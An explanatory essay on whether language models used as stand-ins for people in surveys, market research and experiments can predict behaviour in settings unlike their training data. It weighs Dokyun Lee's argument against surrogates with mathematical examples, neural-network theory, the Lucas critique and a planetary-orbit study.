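# Why language models used as stand-ins for people struggle to predict behaviour beyond their training data

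## Language models as stand-ins for people, and three kinds of prediction

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a vast body of text to predict how a text will continue. Since the early 2020s, researchers and companies have given these models survey questions, economic games and product ideas, and treated the replies as estimates of how people would reply. A model used in place of people in this way is called a surrogate.

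Language models used as surrogates for people often reproduce what people have already told pollsters and experimenters. It is much less certain whether they can predict behaviour in circumstances unlike any on record, where predictions would be most useful because there is no data to consult. Critics hold that a model can closely fit records of human behaviour without capturing what produced it. Defenders point to tests in which surrogates did well on new material. To judge between these views, a reader needs to know how people build surrogates and what "new" can mean.

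### How a model comes to answer as a person

During training, the model receives the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that really follows more probable. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that might assign a high probability to "home" and a low one to "bananas" after "Can you come", but the reverse after "Can you eat". In symbols, the model supplies p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. To write a longer text, the program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. Because the draw is partly random, the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

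Much of the text that language models learn to predict consists of people talking, arguing and deciding, which gives the models a basis for imitating people. The AI company Anthropic argues in *The persona selection model* that a sufficiently accurate predictor of text has to learn to simulate the characters who appear in it. Developers then train the model further so that it answers as one character, a helpful assistant. This second stage has benefits and drawbacks for anyone who wants a stand-in for a person. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper broadly in favour of simulation, warn that an agreeable assistant may make an unrealistically agreeable research subject.

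The simplest way to get a model to answer as someone other than the assistant is a persona prompt, an instruction that describes that person. Anthis and colleagues give the example "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man." The survey question follows, and the model answers it in character.

Many persona prompts together produce a silicon sample, a set of simulated respondents. Argyle and colleagues introduced the term along with an argument for the method. People who write on the internet do not mirror the voting population, so a model's unprompted opinion is a poor guide to public opinion. But the share of people who vote a certain way, P(V), breaks down into two parts:

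P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

Here B is a backstory (a person's age, race, party, churchgoing and so on), and the sum runs over all backstories. A good survey already supplies P(B), the share of the population with each backstory, so the model has to supply only P(V | B), the probability of each vote given a backstory. The team therefore wrote a first-person backstory for each respondent in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, complete a sentence like "In 2016, I voted for...".

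The model's choice matched the respondent's reported vote in 85% of cases for the 2012 election, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020. Some votes were easy to predict because the backstory included party identification. Agreement reached 97% among strong partisans, but was 53%, little better than chance, among pure independents in 2020. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, before the 2020 election. From 2016 to 2020 the model's average probability of a Trump vote rose from 43.2% to 47.2%, while the share among survey respondents fell from 47.7% to 41.2%. The model therefore predicted individual votes well but got the direction of change between the elections wrong, although the 2020 backstories also lacked two items that the earlier ones had.

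A silicon sample treats each call to the model as one draw from the range of answers that the people being simulated would give, but later models' answers can vary too little for this to work. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a case in which a model gave the same answer in all 200 calls. When asked in a single call how the answers should divide, the same model gave the correct split of 70% and 30%.

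A digital twin is a surrogate built to answer as one particular real person. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to put that person's earlier survey answers, interview transcripts and other personal information in the prompt. In the best-known project, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for one to two hours each and gave the model the transcripts. The twins were 85% as accurate at reproducing people's survey answers as the people themselves were two weeks later. This score accounts for the fact that people do not always repeat their own answers. If a person gives the same answer 80% of the time, a twin that matches that person's answer 68% of the time scores 85%.

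Researchers can also change the model instead of the prompt by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, in this case records of human choices. The research centre Helmholtz Munich fine-tuned its model Centaur on more than ten million decisions from 160 behavioural experiments, according to the centre's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*.

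### Why people want surrogates

The most obvious reason to use language models in place of people is cost. In one of three studies by Argyle and colleagues, GPT-3 listed words that describe Republicans and Democrats, and running the model cost $29. Simulated respondents also answer almost at once and do not tire of long questionnaires. Hullman and colleagues list more ambitious hopes from the research literature, such as studying elites and small minorities whom pollsters struggle to reach, and studying past or future attitudes. Anthis and colleagues add the hope of simulating government policies too large to test in an experiment.

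Market researchers have quickly adopted the idea. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method that the consultancy PyMC Labs developed with the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive. Across 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses, the method reproduced people's product rankings about 90% as reliably as people reproduce their own.

Simile, a company in Palo Alto, California, that sells simulated customers and citizens, makes the boldest commercial promise. *The Simulation Company*, a statement on its website, says it is developing a model that "predicts human behavior in any situation, at any scale". *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $2 billion in July 2026, and that the pharmacy chain CVS Health had used 400,000 of its AI twins of real consumers to find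 ways to get patients to take their medicine. Simile reports its own accuracy as 85–99%. Academics have made similar claims. Marcel Binz, who co-led the Centaur project, told Helmholtz Munich that Centaur can predict behaviour "in any situation described in natural language".

### Recall, interpolation and extrapolation

Predictions about "any situation" vary widely in difficulty. In *Predicting human behaviour*, a newsletter essay about a 2026 talk by the researcher Dokyun Lee, Stafford sets out a simple scheme for telling them apart. Let X be a setting, the full situation a person responds to: the question, rules, incentives, population and time. Let Y be what people do in it. Suppose the training data contain three observed pairs, (X1, Y1), (X2, Y2) and (X3, Y3).

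Recall is giving the right output for a case that was in the training data. Given X1, the model returns Y1. For example, if a polling organisation published the result of a survey question and the table was in the training text, a model can repeat the figure even if it has learned nothing about why people answered as they did.

Interpolation is predicting a new case that lies among the cases seen in training. If the pollster published answers to the same question for 25-year-olds and 45-year-olds, a user might ask the model how 35-year-olds would answer. That figure was never published, but a guess between the two known figures will usually be close. It can still be wrong if people in their mid-thirties differ from both groups for some reason specific to their age.

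Extrapolation is predicting a case outside the range or kind of cases seen in training, a new X4 for which the model must produce Y4. A company planning a new kind of product needs this sort of prediction. There are no sales figures or reviews for anything close to the product, and the nearest cases on record may be misleading. According to Stafford, Lee contends that users can't infer anything about how well a model extrapolates from its success at recall and interpolation.

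Whether a prediction counts as interpolation or extrapolation depends on how much data the model has seen. In defence of using language models as stand-ins for people, Anthis and colleagues argue that even if the models only interpolate, enough data could let them cover much of the behaviour that social scientists want to explain. The argument is fair, and how far it supports using these models depends on how often the questions people actually ask fall within the range the data covers.

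A correct answer alone doesn't show which kind of prediction a model has made. The main reason is contamination, the presence of a test or its answers in the model's training data. A model trained on the published results of an experiment can reproduce them perfectly, and an observer will mistake this recall for a better kind of prediction. Hullman and colleagues found that researchers who validate surrogates rarely check for contamination. Three of the studies that Anthis and colleagues reviewed used data that could not have been in the model's training data.

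One safeguard is to test a model on results from after its training cut-off, the date after which nothing entered its training data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither model's training data can include a survey carried out in March 2026. But a late date excludes only recall, because a result newer than the model can still be very similar to its training data. GPT-3's training data could not have included the results of the 2020 election, but the parties and one of the two candidates were the same as in 2016, and most of the information needed to predict votes was how different kinds of Americans tend to vote.

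### The directions in which a setting can be new

With a single variable X, novelty is distance from the known points. Human settings have many features, so a case can be familiar in one respect and new in another. Predicting how 35-year-olds will vote ten years from now, for example, requires interpolating in age but extrapolating in time.

The smallest change is to the wording. Most people would give the same answer to a question rephrased without changing its meaning, but Stafford notes that such rephrasing can reverse a language model's answer. A new population is a larger change. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a study that simulated answers to the European Social Survey. When the respondent's country wasn't mentioned, the simulated country averages bore no relation to the real ones (a median correlation of −0.03). Adding the country raised the median correlation to 0.52,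 though the correlation varied a good deal between questions.

Predicting behaviour at a different time is a separate kind of extrapolation, because people change even when the question stays the same. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, uses the term "temporal validity" for the problem of applying a study's findings to another time, and argues that social knowledge goes out of date faster when its subject changes quickly. The problem predates language models and also affects studies of real people.

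The rules can also change, and so can the kind of task. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines these changes separately, using families of economic games. In one family, players decide how much of their money to put into a shared pot; in another, three players bargain over chips whose value to each player is private. The researchers gave the model short profiles of how earlier players had behaved, then tested it against different people playing under different rules, such as bargaining with four types of chip instead of two or three. Within each family, the best profiles brought the simulations much closer to the human results. Profiles carried over from one family to another gave uneven gains, and some simulations were less accurate than with no profile. A surrogate that predicts well for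 new people and new rules may therefore still predict poorly in a new kind of game.

### How researchers measure agreement

Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two sets of figures rise and fall together, regardless of their size. If three advertisements raise people's interest in a product by 1, 2 and 3 points, and the surrogate predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction is double the true effect. Hullman and colleagues cite two large comparisons with human experiments in which the models also overstated the effects, with correlations of roughly 0.5 and 0.85.

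Averages can also mislead by hiding disagreement. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 5, half of a group answers 1 and the other half answers 5, while every simulated respondent answers 3. Both averages are 3, even though the surrogate has replaced a divided group with a neutral one. Measuring the distance between the two distributions of answers reveals the error. Na and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that the answers in one set would have to move to match the other set. Here every answer has to move 2 points, so the distance is 2. Identical distributions have a distance of 0.

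Raw distances are hard to interpret, so Na and colleagues convert theirs to a score on which 0 is an uninformed guess and 100 is the match expected between two samples of real people. In the shared-pot games, the model scored −1.0 without a profile and 65.5 with the best one.

The third measure, used for experiments, is the treatment effect, which is the difference an intervention makes to an outcome compared with no intervention. To compare effects across studies with different scales, researchers divide each one by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. If a message raises support for a policy from 50 to 54 on a 100-point scale, and individual answers have an SD of 20, the effect is 0.2 SD. Hullman and colleagues report from several studies that simulated answers are too narrowly spread, which distorts this measure even when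 the predicted change is correct. A surrogate that predicts the same four-point rise, but whose simulated answers have an SD of only 10, gives an effect of 0.4 SD, twice the human figure.

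## The argument that fitting human data does not reveal what produced it

Dokyun Lee of Boston University argued against using language models as surrogates for people in a 2026 talk, "Scylla Ex Machina: The Illusion of LLMs as Human Surrogates", at VIDE, an online seminar on the digital economy. Stafford explains the core of Lee's argument by comparison with physics. The same laws of motion predict the path of a ball kicked in New York and of a rocket launched from Malindi in Kenya, because they describe what makes objects move. Such a generating principle is the causal rule or process that produced the observed data, and it also determines what happens in cases nobody has observed. In Lee's view, language models capture the data without the principle, so nothing ensures that their predictions hold in a new setting.

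The argument has five premises:

1. A language model is a function approximator, a flexible model that learns a mapping from inputs to outputs by fitting examples. It will fit whatever pattern the examples contain, even random noise.
2. A good fit does not identify the generating principle, because different principles can produce the same observations.
3. Success at recall and interpolation therefore tells a user nothing about extrapolation.
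4. Nobody can validate a model's predictions for a truly new setting, because no human data from that setting exist yet.
5. People adapt to their circumstances and differ from one another, so past observations are a poorer guide to their behaviour than to the behaviour of physical objects.

Lee concludes that a surrogate's answers about new settings will be plausible, but that users have no grounds for relying on them. Stafford goes further and calls the answers "useless" to the extent that the setting is new.

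*LLMs as Function Approximators* (Schlangen, 2024) shows how a language model can be described as a function approximator. A prompt usually contains a task description and a particular case to apply it to. If the user keeps the description fixed and changes only the case, the model behaves as a function from cases to answers. With a surrogate, the persona prompt is the description and each survey question is a case. The user hopes that the resulting function matches the one from questions to the answers that real people of that kind would give. Schlangen leaves open whether a match on test questions comes from memorisation, interpolation or extrapolation.

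### Two curves through the same three points

More than one rule can fit the same data, so a good fit does not show which rule produced them. For example, suppose the true rule is y = x², and someone has observed it at x = 1, 2 and 3. The curve y = x² + (x−1)(x−2)(x−3) passes through the same three points, because the added product is zero at each of them, but it differs from y = x² everywhere else.

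| x | y = x² | y = x² + (x−1)(x−2)(x−3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 5.875 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 22 |
| 10 | 100 | 604 |

A model that had learned the second curve would score perfectly on recall. It would also do well on an interpolation test at 2.5, where its answer is only 6% too low. At 10 its answer is six times too high, but nobody could tell that from the earlier scores.

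More data help but do not remove the problem. An observation at x = 4, where the true value is 16, rules out the second curve but not x² + (x−1)(x−2)(x−3)(x−4), which fits all four points and gives 3,124 at x = 10. However many points there are, adding to x² a product that is zero at every one of them gives another curve that fits.

Interpolation is also unsafe unless we assume the curve is fairly smooth. Multiplying the added product in the second curve by 100 produces a curve that still fits the three original points but gives −31.25 at 2.5. The pollster's guess about 35-year-olds likewise relies on knowing that opinion tends to change gradually with age, which can't be learned from the two published figures.

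### What results about neural networks add

The claim that neural networks can fit almost anything has a mathematical basis. *Transformers Are Universally Consistent* (2025) summarises the classical universal approximation theorem. A network with a single hidden layer, one row of simple computing units between input and output, can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired if the layer is wide enough and the inputs stay within a bounded region. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) proved a similar result for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*

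These theorems concern what a network could represent, so they make it hard to argue that transformers are too simple to model human behaviour. But they show only that suitable parameter values exist, and training on a particular body of text may not find them. The theorems also apply only within the bounded region, so they don't support extrapolation beyond it.

An experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) bears on Lee's remark about random noise. The researchers took CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and gave each training image a category at random. Standard networks still learned these labels perfectly, without any change to the training settings. On new images their error rate was 90%, the same as random guessing.

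A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that there was anything to learn. But a network that can fit noise may still have learned something from real data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) compares training on the original labels with training on random ones. Error on the training images is low in both cases, but error on new images is low only with the original labels. Similarly, a language model that can memorise what people do may have done more than memorise it, and only tests on new cases can show whether it has.

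Neither result shows what a network does far from its data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies this for networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so its graph is a line with one bend. A network of ReLUs combines many such bends and can follow a curve closely wherever there are data. Xu and colleagues proved that the predictions of a two-layer ReLU network approach a straight line along any direction leading away from the origin. In their experiments, this happened almost as soon as the inputs left the training range.

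Suppose a network has learned the rule y = x² well between −3 and 3, and beyond 3 it continues in a straight line with the slope the curve has there, which is 6. At x = 10 it would give 9 + 6 × 7 = 51, about half the true value of 100. Xu and colleagues found failures of this kind for quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

They also found that extrapolation succeeded when the shape built into the network suited the rule it had to learn. ReLU networks extrapolated straight-line rules well if the training data covered every direction. Networks with quadratic units instead of ReLUs extrapolated quadratic rules when they had two layers, but not when they had four.

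These results don't apply directly to surrogates. The proof assumes a network of infinite width trained in infinitely small steps, and the experiments used simple networks with numerical inputs. A transformer has other components and works on words, for which "a straight line away from the origin" has no obvious meaning. The work of Xu and colleagues therefore doesn't prove that language models can't extrapolate about people, but it does make Lee's second premise concrete. Outside the data, a prediction depends on how the network is built and trained, and a user can't see this from the quality of the fit alone.

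### An older version from economics

Economists met a similar problem long before language models. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas published "Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique", which criticised using relations fitted to past data to forecast the effects of new policies. Lucas pointed out that these relations depend on what people expect, which in turn depends on the policy in force. A new policy can therefore change the relations used to forecast its effects.

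Unemployment and inflation provide the standard illustration. Suppose that the true rule is

u = 5 − 0.5 × (π − πᵉ)

where u is the unemployment rate, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expect, all in per cent. For years the central bank aims at 2% inflation, and people expect 2%. Inflation varies a little by accident, and in a year when it reaches 4%, unemployment is 4%. An analyst who fits a line to these years will conclude that 6% inflation would reduce unemployment to 3%. The government then makes 6% its policy. People come to expect 6%, the term in brackets falls to zero, and unemployment goes back to 5%.

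The analyst's line was accurate for every year on record. It failed because expectations had never changed during those years, so nobody could tell from the data that they mattered. Lucas's remedy was to model what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and how they form expectations. In Lee's terms, this is a search for the generating principle.

Lucas gives a reason why Lee's fifth premise might be true, and some guidance on when it matters. A new toothpaste flavour is unlikely to change what people expect of the world, but a new tax or benefit may well do so. Simulating large government policies, one of the more ambitious hopes for surrogates, is therefore among their riskier uses.

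A language model does have one advantage over the analyst's line. People write down their reasons and expectations as well as their actions, and economists have written a great deal about the mistake that Lucas described. A model trained on this text could use it to predict that people will adjust. Only experiments can settle whether it does so when it answers as a consumer or a voter.

### The claim that the task is impossible

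Lee's argument allows for a surrogate to be right by luck or by good design. Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, cognitive scientists at Radboud University, and their colleagues defend a much stronger position in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They offer a proof that learning to approximate human behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that the time and data needed grow to astronomical amounts as situations become more complex.

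They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and any learning method that anyone might ever invent. Dr. Ingenia can draw as many pairs of situations and human behaviours as time allows, and has to find a program A of limited size that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, Bₛ is the set of behaviours people might show in it, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and n measures how long a description the situation needs. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of blind guessing. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to beat that by a small margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as situations grow more complex, though not too quickly, and Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time.

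The proof works by contradiction, starting from a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved intractable. Someone receives samples from a source that labels each input 0 or 1, and is promised that either some short program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to decide which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method, anyone could solve the puzzle efficiently by running the method on the samples and checking whether the resulting program beat chance. No efficient solution to the puzzle exists, so the learning method cannot exist either.

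Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the near future is a "decoy" that fails to capture human behaviour "even approximately". Radboud University's June 2026 news release, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, repeats the claim when discussing psychologists who use AI in place of human participants.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies a gap in applying the puzzle to people. The source in the puzzle can be almost anything that a computer can sample efficiently, including a cryptographic function designed to make its outputs unpredictable. Human behaviour is a particular source with a lot of structure. Human chess players' moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. The proof shows that every learning method fails on some source, but not that human behaviour is such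 a source. Guerzhoy adds that the same reasoning, applied to photographs and their labels instead of human behaviour, would prove that computers cannot learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although they have done so for years.

The objection succeeds, so the theorem no longer gives a reason to think that human behaviour is unlearnable, though Guerzhoy acknowledges that the question remains open. Even a repaired proof might not matter much to most users of surrogates. Van Rooij and Guest accept in a footnote to *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems may predict human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks". A company that wants to rank six shampoos needs a surrogate only for that task and can do without a model of all human cognition.

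### What lies inside the data

Lee's third premise depends on a distinction between interpolation and extrapolation. When cases have many features, mathematicians often define this distinction using the convex hull of the known cases. For points on a flat surface, the hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. A new case counts as interpolation if it falls inside the hull and extrapolation if it falls outside.

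Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, show that this definition fails when cases have many features. They cite a theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball in d dimensions. For large d, a new point will almost certainly fall outside the hull of the existing points unless there are more than roughly 2^(d/2) / d of them. With 100 features that is about 11 trillion points, and with 200 it is about 6 × 10²⁷. This happens because a case with many features is nearly always extreme in some combination of them.

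Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took the features a trained network computes for ImageNet photographs and checked how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share was 90% with 10 features, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. Yet networks classify such images very well. The researchers infer that current models extrapolate all the time, and that being outside the hull does not indicate a bad prediction.

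Models can evidently extrapolate in this sense, since they do so constantly, but that does not refute Lee, because it shows only that the hull is a poor measure of novelty. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out that if the data have many dimensions, predicting test cases requires this kind of extrapolation even when they come from the same source as the training cases. A survey respondent described by 100 characteristics will lie outside the hull of the other respondents, even if their answers are ordinary. How far a case lies outside the hull also matters. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test images lie outside the hull of the training images, but only to a limited extent.

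Xu and colleagues use a more helpful definition, in which a model extrapolates when a case lies outside the support of the training distribution (the set of cases that the source of the training data could have produced). Predicting the answers of one more respondent to the same poll is then interpolation, while predicting behaviour in a game with new rules is extrapolation. This definition matches how people usually talk about new settings and keeps the distinction that Lee's argument depends on.

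The definition is still hard to apply to people, because novelty depends on which features drive behaviour. For example, a café chain that has sold coffee at $3 to $5 to customers who earn $1,000 a week might plan to open in a place where people earn $300 a week and charge $1.20. In dollars, the new price is well outside the range in the data. As a share of weekly income it is 0.4%, which is within the existing range of 0.3% to 0.5%. The chain can't tell whether it is extrapolating unless it already knows part of the generating principle, namely whether customers respond to the price itself or to the price relative to their income.

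*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) raises a further difficulty for language models. It argues that a model trained on sequences of words should generalise to similar sequences, but that similar wording does not ensure similar meaning. A question can look familiar and still describe a situation that people would see as quite different. *Can AI Stand in for Your Consumers?* (Lee, 2026), a set of webinar slides, makes the related point that nobody has a reliable measure of the distance between two tasks or two people, so users can't tell how far they are moving from cases where a surrogate has worked. Lee's point is a better argument than the bare claim that interpolation and extrapolation differ, because it identifies a measure that users need and lack.

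### Scientific theories face the same gap

Finite data also leave open which scientific theory is correct. Newton's law of gravity fitted the astronomical records of its time, but so did infinitely many other formulas that made different predictions about later observations. If a good fit tells us nothing about new cases, that undermines predictions in physics as well as those from language models. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Lee, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) says that success on one task does not guarantee success on another, however similar the two are. That is correct, but it applies equally to using the findings of an experiment on people in Boston to predict behaviour in Chicago.

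People rely on such findings because the world has turned out to be fairly regular. Guerzhoy, citing the philosopher David Hume, calls the success of this kind of inference a contingent fact about the universe. Anyone who claims that such inference fails for human behaviour needs evidence about that behaviour.

Prediction does not always require a generating principle either. Van Rooij and Guest note that people used tables to predict the tides long before anyone could explain them. They use the example as a fair warning against mistaking prediction for explanation. But the tables predicted future tides correctly because the process behind the tides stayed the same, and they could go wrong if engineers reshaped a harbour. A surrogate without any causal understanding might likewise predict well for as long as the relevant habits last.

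Defenders of surrogates also argue, more ambitiously, that a model may learn the principle because that is the most compact way to fit the data. In the earlier example, x² is shorter than its rival, and the difference grows with the amount of data. With a million observations, the rival would need a million factors, while x² would stay the same length. If training favours shorter solutions, large and varied data should push a model towards the rule that produced them.

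This could happen, but nothing ensures it. The experiment with random labels shows that networks can memorise their training data, so any preference for compact solutions has to come from the training process. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* treats why such networks generalise at all as an unsolved puzzle. What counts as compact also depends on the network. For a ReLU network, the simplest way to continue a curve is a straight line, which is why the network fails to extrapolate x². A language model compresses text about people, and a stereotype can be a very compact summary of what people write about pensioners without being a good account of how pensioners decide.

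### Checking a prediction before the data exist

Schröder and colleagues describe a dilemma that earlier critics raised. If researchers are unsure whether a surrogate is accurate, they have to check it against human answers, and once they have those answers they no longer need the surrogate. Gao and colleagues find the same circularity in fine-tuning, which requires plenty of varied human data, while surrogates are most attractive where such data are scarce. Lee's slides compare using a surrogate to interviewing a parrot about its owner's mental health. The parrot may be right, but the interviewer can only find out by talking to the owner.

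The dilemma applies to any single prediction but is less serious for a long series of them. Weather forecasters cannot check tomorrow's forecast today, but people trust them because of their record on thousands of earlier days. Researchers can build a similar record by testing surrogates on settings that were new to the model and for which human results arrived later. Such a record supports the next prediction only if the next setting is new in a similar way, so the missing measure of distance is a problem here too.

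Some uses don't need a trustworthy prediction. Hullman and colleagues describe researchers using simulated answers to decide which hypotheses to test, then running the study on people. Lee doubts that this saves anything if nobody knows when the simulation is right. But Lee does accept surrogates in a narrow setting with plenty of data and regular checks against people, and describes this as scaling up research rather than exploring new questions.

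### Which premises are logical and which are empirical

The second premise is a matter of logic. More than one principle could have generated any finite set of observations, and better language models will not change that. The first premise is partly mathematical, since theorems establish what large networks can represent, but what a particular model has learned from human text is an empirical question.

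Lee's third premise is too strong as stated. Logic supports the weaker claim that success at recall and interpolation does not guarantee success at extrapolation. Whether it makes successful extrapolation more likely depends on how stable the behaviour is and what kind of rule the model has learned, which are both empirical questions. Recall is the weakest evidence, because a lookup table could achieve it.

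The fourth premise is true by definition at the moment of prediction, but it is again an empirical matter how many of the questions companies and researchers ask are "truly new". The fifth premise is also an empirical matter, because people's loyalty to a political party may last for decades, while their opinion of a new gadget may change within a week.

By Lee's argument, therefore, those who sell or use surrogates for new settings have to show that the surrogates work there, though the argument doesn't prove that they must fail. Testing whether a model has learned the principle that generated its data, or only fits the data well, is easier when scientists already know the principle, as they do for the orbits of planets.

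## Planetary orbits: a model that predicts paths without the law of gravity

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler worked out from observations that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. He could use this pattern to predict the planets' positions very accurately without knowing the laws that produced it. Isaac Newton later derived the same ellipses from general laws of motion and gravity.

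Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. This is a clean test of Lee's premise that a good fit does not identify the principle that generated the data, because the researchers had used Newton's law to create the orbits and so knew which principle to look for.

### Training on ten million solar systems

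The team simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They recorded the x and y coordinates of each body every week in half the systems and every six months in the rest. To turn these positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. A transformer with 109 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers) then learned to predict the next token, as a language model does with text.

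The model predicted positions very well in solar systems left out of the training data, with an R² (the share of the variation in positions that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. Its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead, than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is. These test systems came from the same simulator as the training data, so this was interpolation.

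### Reading off the law

Newton's law gives the force F between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at distance r:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Under the law of gravity, doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force between them to a quarter. A network that used this law to predict paths would already have most of what it needs to predict forces, so a few examples should be enough to teach it.

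Vafa and colleagues first fine-tuned the network on our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. It predicted the force at the other points poorly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and tested it on 1,000 others. They made this test fairly easy by including two true forces from every test system in the training data and scoring only the points that most resembled the training cases.

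To find the rule the network was following, the researchers used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. They ran it on five random samples of the network's predictions, calling each sample a galaxy.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant | Quantities it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² | both masses, distance |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1 / (1/r + m₂) | star's mass, distance |
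| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) | planet's mass |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) | planet's mass |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | planet's mass, distance |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) | star's mass |

None of these formulas is close to Newton's law, and three of them leave out distance. The formula for Galaxy 2 always gives a value between 0.54 and 1, so the force could never double. Under Newton's law, the force on a planet becomes a hundred times stronger when its distance from its star falls to a tenth.

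The researchers also tried a very simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, and estimated each force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on its predictions returned Newton's law all five times, which shows that the search itself could find the law.

The formulas probably changed because no short formula describes the network's predictions, and the search fit a different chance pattern each time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which goes a little too far because all five samples came from one fine-tuned network and differed only by chance. On either reading, the network was not using Newton's law to predict forces.

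### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity that depends on the planets' masses and motions. The paper's main contribution is a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some functions rather than others when the data allow many. The probe exposes this bias by giving the learner a few examples of a new task and checking what it predicts for other inputs.

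The probe needs a definition of the system's state, meaning the facts that determine what happens next. For a planet, these are the masses and the relative positions and velocities. A model that has learned the system should treat two cases alike if they are in the same state, however different they look.

The simplest example in the paper is a row of positions. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) describes it as a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out "right", "left" or "stay" as it moves. If the frog starts on the first pad, the calls "right, stay" and "right, right, left" both leave it on the second. The researchers trained networks to predict the next call, then invented new tasks by giving each pad a random label, 0 or 1. For each task they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the network on 100 labelled examples and collected its predictions for other sequences.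 After 100 such tasks they calculated two scores:

R = Pr(same prediction | same state)

D = 1 − Pr(same prediction | different states)

A network that gives every sequence the same label gets a perfect R but a D of zero, so the probe needs both. On the rescaled scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The networks did well with two or three pads, but their scores fell as the row got longer. With five pads, the transformer scored 0.48 on R and 0.68 on D, although its top prediction for the next call was always legal.

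The 100 new tasks for the orbits were simple linear functions of the planets' state. The fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states. Their predictions also often differed when the orbits were in nearly the same state.

The team also used Othello, a board game in which two players place discs on a grid of 64 squares. The state is the arrangement of discs, and the networks learned only from lists of moves. The transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time, but the model scored only 0.70 on R and 0.62 on D. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often put discs in the wrong places and still got the set of legal next moves right, so it had learned as much about the board as it needed to predict moves.

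A network that scores poorly on the probe may still have learned something useful from training, though. On the new task of judging which colour had more discs on the board, the transformer trained on Othello games was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an identical transformer without that training.

### Was it a fair test?

The network was small by the standards of modern language models and was trained only on orbits. Newton's law is valuable because it applies to so much besides orbits, but a network that only has to continue orbits can do so using ellipses. Vafa told MIT that the team was asking whether models had so far moved from making predictions to learning general principles, not whether they could.

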